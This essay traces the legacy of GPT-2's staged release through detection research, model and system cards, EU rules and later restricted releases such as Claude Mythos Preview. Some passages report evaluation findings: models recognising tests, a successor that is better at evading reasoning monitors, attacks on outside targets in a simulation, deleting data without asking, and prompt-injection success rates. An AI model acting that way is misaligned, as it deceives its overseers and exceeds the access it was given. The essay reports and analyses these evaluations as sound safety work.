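Withholding the training data had a longer-lasting effect. The Brown students had built a substitute for WebText, called OpenWebText. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* reports that in early 2023 it was the most downloaded of some 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face. Gokaslan attributes this to OpenAI never having released the original. Facebook had also used OpenWebText to help train RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its November detector, so the detector depended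 partly on the work of people who had got round OpenAI's restrictions.

### Does release help defenders?

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) provides the evidence for Zellers's argument. The paper's model, Grover, writes a complete news article, including the headline, date and byline. A user can set any of these in advance, which makes Grover easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated articles from propaganda websites as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote them, with the average rating rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

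To test detection, the team trained several programs, including Grover itself, on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human-written ones, then had them classify new articles. Grover reached 92% accuracy, while the best other detector reached 73%.

The test favored Grover in two ways. Grover's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, while the language models it was compared with had at most 355 million, so size may explain part of the difference. The detector also started from a snapshot of the model that wrote the fakes, saved seven-eighths of the way through its training. A defender will rarely have a model so similar to the attacker's. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers reported that Grover could also identify GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. But the Middlebury researchers found, in a small test, that Grover missed most of the output from versions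 of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned.

Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also makes misuse possible, and that no defence is impenetrable. They also countered with a technical finding that RoBERTa, which isn't built to write text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. If that holds generally, defenders need plenty of a generator's output for training but don't need the generator itself, and OpenAI had been publishing GPT-2's output since May. This argument is weaker when attackers fine-tune a model, because defenders must be able to do the same to learn what the altered text looks like.

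This is a good argument for giving the weights to researchers, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. Zellers's practice was closer to OpenAI's than the debate suggested. His team published Grover's code and its smaller versions, but at first shared the largest only with researchers who applied. More than 30 teams got it, compared with OpenAI's four partners. Zellers called his vetting slow and unilateral, and wanted the research community to agree on common rules, perhaps by letting reviewers vote on whether to publish a model's weights. In September 2019 the team let anyone download the largest Grover, since other groups had by then published large models too.

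His other argument for openness was that a serious attacker wouldn't need Grover. Training the largest version had cost $35,000, and a well-funded group could train something bigger. This is hard to dispute, but it also means that whether a model is released makes little difference to such a group.

### Jack Clark's retrospective

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, had defended the decision in public. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that every misuse on the February list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems, far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use of language models so far has been filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

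Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by asking what an evil version of itself would do with the model. Very few organisations have that much skill. Misuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a simple public interface for generating text could enable unskilled attackers, but they couldn't say when one would arrive. Clark also regrets that OpenAI offered so few experiments to support its list of possible misuses. The company had some evidence on synthetic news and none on impersonation.

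Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible for the Brown students, who said they started because OpenAI had withheld the model. It is less convincing for Grover, another of his examples. Grover's developers thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation, and seem to have been responding more to its warning than to its secrecy.

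Clark is most definite about cost. He estimates that the price of training a GPT-2 fell from around $50,000 to $250 in five years, and argues that nobody can control a technology that becomes so cheap so quickly. He uses this to oppose several stricter proposals of 2024, including licences for AI developers. But being able to reproduce old models cheaply doesn't show that delaying the release of new ones is useless. The newest models remain expensive, and a few months may matter more when a model is more capable. Clark still fully endorses only one recommendation from the 2019 post, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread through society.

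## What later model documentation and releases took from GPT-2

Many later model cards and restricted releases resemble GPT-2's, but laboratories had other reasons, including commercial ones, to document their models and keep them private. GPT-2's influence is documented only where a later text quotes the card, reuses its wording or cites GPT-2 as a reason for a decision. The other cases are only similar, although some of the same people were involved.

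### Model cards after GPT-2

The most direct copy of OpenAI's model card is on Hugging Face's download page for the smallest GPT-2, which still gets about 10 million downloads a month. Hugging Face quotes both of OpenAI's out-of-scope statements, on truth and on bias, and says its staff wrote the rest to complete what OpenAI had provided. The copy keeps a flaw from the original card, which draws a conclusion about bias in "all versions" of GPT-2 although OpenAI had left this 124M model out of the comparison.

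Hugging Face also added the examples that the card lacked. It prompted the smallest model with "The White man worked as a" and "The Black man worked as a", and printed five continuations of each. The continuations for the white man included bus conductor, plumber and journalist. Those for the Black man included police sergeant and car salesman, but also slave and "a man-eating monster". Five outputs per group are far too few to measure a bias, and Hugging Face reports no test for its claim that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version. Still, a developer probably learns more about what could go wrong in a product from these ten outputs than from OpenAI's sentence about statistical significance.

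OpenAI reused the card in September 2020 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The new card again credited Mitchell and colleagues and repeated, almost word for word, the list of things researchers might study. But it changed the primary users from researchers to developers who reached the model through OpenAI's own interface, and said that OpenAI had to approve their access.

OpenAI first used the term "system card" in its documentation in April 2022, for the image generator DALL-E 2. A system card is a longer safety document that covers a model, its safeguards and its deployment. OpenAI credited the ideas of model cards and system cards, and did so again for GPT-4 in March 2023, so the acknowledged source is the format proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, which OpenAI had first tried on GPT-2. The broader scope made sense because OpenAI now ran the models on its own servers and could filter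 requests or ban users, which it could not do with a downloaded GPT-2.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and went back to calling the document a model card, explaining that other people would build and maintain the systems around these models. The same was true of GPT-2, but testing had changed a great deal since then. OpenAI reported results on BBQ, a standard set of questions for social bias that had no equivalent in 2019. It also fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security, and concluded that even this version was below the "High" risk level in its safety rules. The Middlebury researchers had used the same basic method when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing.

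### The GPT-2 card beside a current system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, is a good comparison for the GPT-2 card because it covers most of the same items in detail.

| Item | GPT-2, November 2019 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Research first, then writing aids, art and games | Tests set in coding, web browsing, office work and health |
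| Training data | WebText, its cut-off date and its 1,000 most common sites | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information |
| Truth | No support for uses that need true text | Error rates on conversations that users had flagged as wrong |
| Social bias | One comparison of two models | No chapter on bias among the first nine; some tests cover hateful content |
| Misuse | A reference to earlier discussion | Tests of attempts to get round the model's refusals or hijack its instructions |
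| Behaviour under evaluation | Nothing | How often the model's written reasoning mentions testing or grading |
| Outside testers | None named | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |

The entry on truth has changed most. OpenAI excluded every use of GPT-2 that depended on accurate text, but it now scores its models on medical questions. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on a test built around clinicians' work, up from 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

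The GPT-2 model card is more informative about training data than OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The newer card lists broad categories, such as public web pages, material from partners and information from users, which is much less detailed than a list of sites. Social bias, the main concern of Mitchell and colleagues, also no longer appears near the front of the document.

OpenAI now documents misuse at length. Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for computer security, which means it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material the model would read while working, such as a web page. They succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

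The comparisons between models also have far more data behind them. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models, simulating the results of any actions they took. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For rare events like these, the standard error of the difference is roughly

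$$\sqrt{34 + 73} \approx 10$$

so the gap of 39 is nearly four standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's bias probes on GPT-2 were far too small for a comparison this fine.

A large sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't account for suspicions the model never wrote down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of testing in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning it allowed. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence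 about the model's alignment either way.

When OpenAI wrote the GPT-2 card, testing was difficult because nobody knew which prompts to try. That problem remains, and now the model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor released in November showed more signs of this awareness than Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers this a setback because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

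Outside testers have found problems that the developer's own tests missed. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced extremely hard hacking problems with an improper shortcut planted nearby, and never attacked the shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulation in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute doesn't yet know how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated explains these results.

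OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra before release because of an outside finding. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. SecureBio got access on 26 October, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. This resembles the partnership-based sharing of 2019, but the GPT-2 partners had access for months, and they mostly studied a model that OpenAI was not going to alter.

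### What European law requires

Developers decided for themselves what to put in these cards, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, parameter count, licence, training data, computing power and energy use, as well as the methods used to detect bias in the data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, must also document their evaluations and any adversarial testing.

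Most of this overlaps with the template by Mitchell and colleagues, but the readers are different. The documentation goes to regulators on request, and a shorter version goes to companies that build on the model. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. In its form for the summary, the Commission asks large providers to name the top 10%, by volume, of the web domains they collected from. OpenAI had voluntarily published a similar list for WebText, but the Act does not mention GPT-2, so the resemblance alone does not show influence.

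GPT-2 itself would probably fall outside these rules. OpenAI trained the largest version on 256 processor cores, each capable of about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, for about a week, or $6 \times 10^5$ seconds. Even at full speed that gives

$$256 \times (6 \times 10^{13}) \times (6 \times 10^{5}) \approx 9 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. The Commission's guidelines generally count a text generator as a general-purpose model only above $10^{23}$, more than ten times as many.

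### From staged release to controlled access

Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019, and some said so. OpenAI reported that August that Hugging Face and the team behind Grover had "explicitly adopted" similar approaches. Hugging Face had built a conversational demonstration on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version of its model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only the 345M version of its text generator, HAIM, and justified this by saying that it matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. But the approach could easily fail if each developer matches what others have already published, because one developer releasing a larger model would raise the limit for all of them.

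Salesforce followed OpenAI in publicly discussing misuse, but it released its 1.6-billion-parameter model, CTRL, in full in September. Before the release, it consulted outside experts, including the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups. It also attached a code of conduct and promised to monitor how people used the model.

The Partnership on AI co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI on publication norms within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement, and that summer the two began a research collaboration to draw up questions for scientists to ask before publishing. In 2021 the Partnership issued recommendations, which were mostly about process. It asked researchers to discuss harmful consequences in their papers, research managers to review those consequences earlier, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The link between the recommendations and GPT-2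 is well documented, but they do not specify when a model is too dangerous to publish.

OpenAI moved away from publishing weights after GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive its output. In published answers to questions about the product, OpenAI said that misuse had been a key concern with GPT-2 and is hard to prevent once a model is public, whereas it could restrict an API to approved customers. It also said that it wanted revenue to pay for research, which gave it a strong commercial reason to choose an API.

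Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, later joined Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these choices on a scale of six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or samples the developer chose | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
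| API | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes a sequence of decisions, while the other five levels describe what people can do with a system. People could download each GPT-2 model on the day OpenAI released it. Solaiman also defines staged release as taking place over a predetermined period, but OpenAI had not set one in February 2019.

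Solaiman found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, particularly large ones, while models under six billion parameters tended to stay relatively open. The timing suggests that GPT-2 may have contributed, but her charts also show more large companies entering the field, and she lists competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding components. GPT-2 may therefore have made restriction more acceptable without being its main cause.

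Her example of a staged release going wrong is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. In 2022 the company first let people use a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. A developer can reduce this risk by giving early users access to the model without the weights, but then researchers can't examine or alter it as freely.

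Stanford researchers, whose call for community norms Solaiman also cites, proposed a review board as a partial answer. The board would assess researchers' requests for access and advise the developer on each one. Zellers had wanted something similar after vetting applicants for Grover by himself.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI described the two gpt-oss models as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. At the August launch, he said he wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and to have the world build on open models made in the United States and based on democratic values. The second reason concerns competition between countries, which was not part of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-2.

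Altman also repeated the February 2019 argument for caution. In July he delayed the release for more safety tests because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Unlike in 2019, OpenAI finished its tests in private and then released both sizes at once, so it could not learn from public use of the smaller model before deciding whether to release the larger one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the comparison with 2019

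On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the project a "differential access program".

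The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* presents this as a return to 2019 with better evidence. It notes that Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, did too. These connections make some influence likely but don't show that GPT-2 affected the decision about Mythos.

The evidence of danger from Anthropic's Mythos Preview is different in kind from the evidence about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had to guess from credibility surveys whether GPT-2 would produce effective propaganda. Researchers can directly test whether an exploit, a method of using a software flaw to make a program do something forbidden, works. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic reported 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview and two from its previous model, which had made several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating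 system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

Some people still suspected a publicity motive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the launch as coming "right out of OpenAI's early playbook", but says the caution may be justified. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves, the same objection Gardner had made to GPT-2. Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted this time.

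Outside tests have mostly supported Willison. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available and had caused no catastrophe, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the exact size of Mythos's lead is uncertain.

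Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws given as much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

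This uncertainty weakens the case for restriction less than it might seem. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If older models could already find flaws, a model that is much better at exploiting them removes the main remaining obstacle. The delay also had a more concrete use than in 2019, because a company can repair a flaw before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI had only hoped that readers would become more sceptical while it held GPT-2 back.

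The restriction on the first Mythos model lasted about nine weeks. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the June launch of Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with unusually strict limits. Anthropic's launch announcement said that Fable's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI has also been releasing models in stages. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a limited first release followed by general access within days.

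The Decoder is therefore right that releasing ever larger versions of a model did not catch on, but developers still release models gradually in another way. They keep the model on their own servers while they widen the group of users and adjust the safeguards. If Fable 5 proves more dangerous than expected, Anthropic can tighten its limits or withdraw it. OpenAI gave up that option for each version of GPT-2 when it published the weights.
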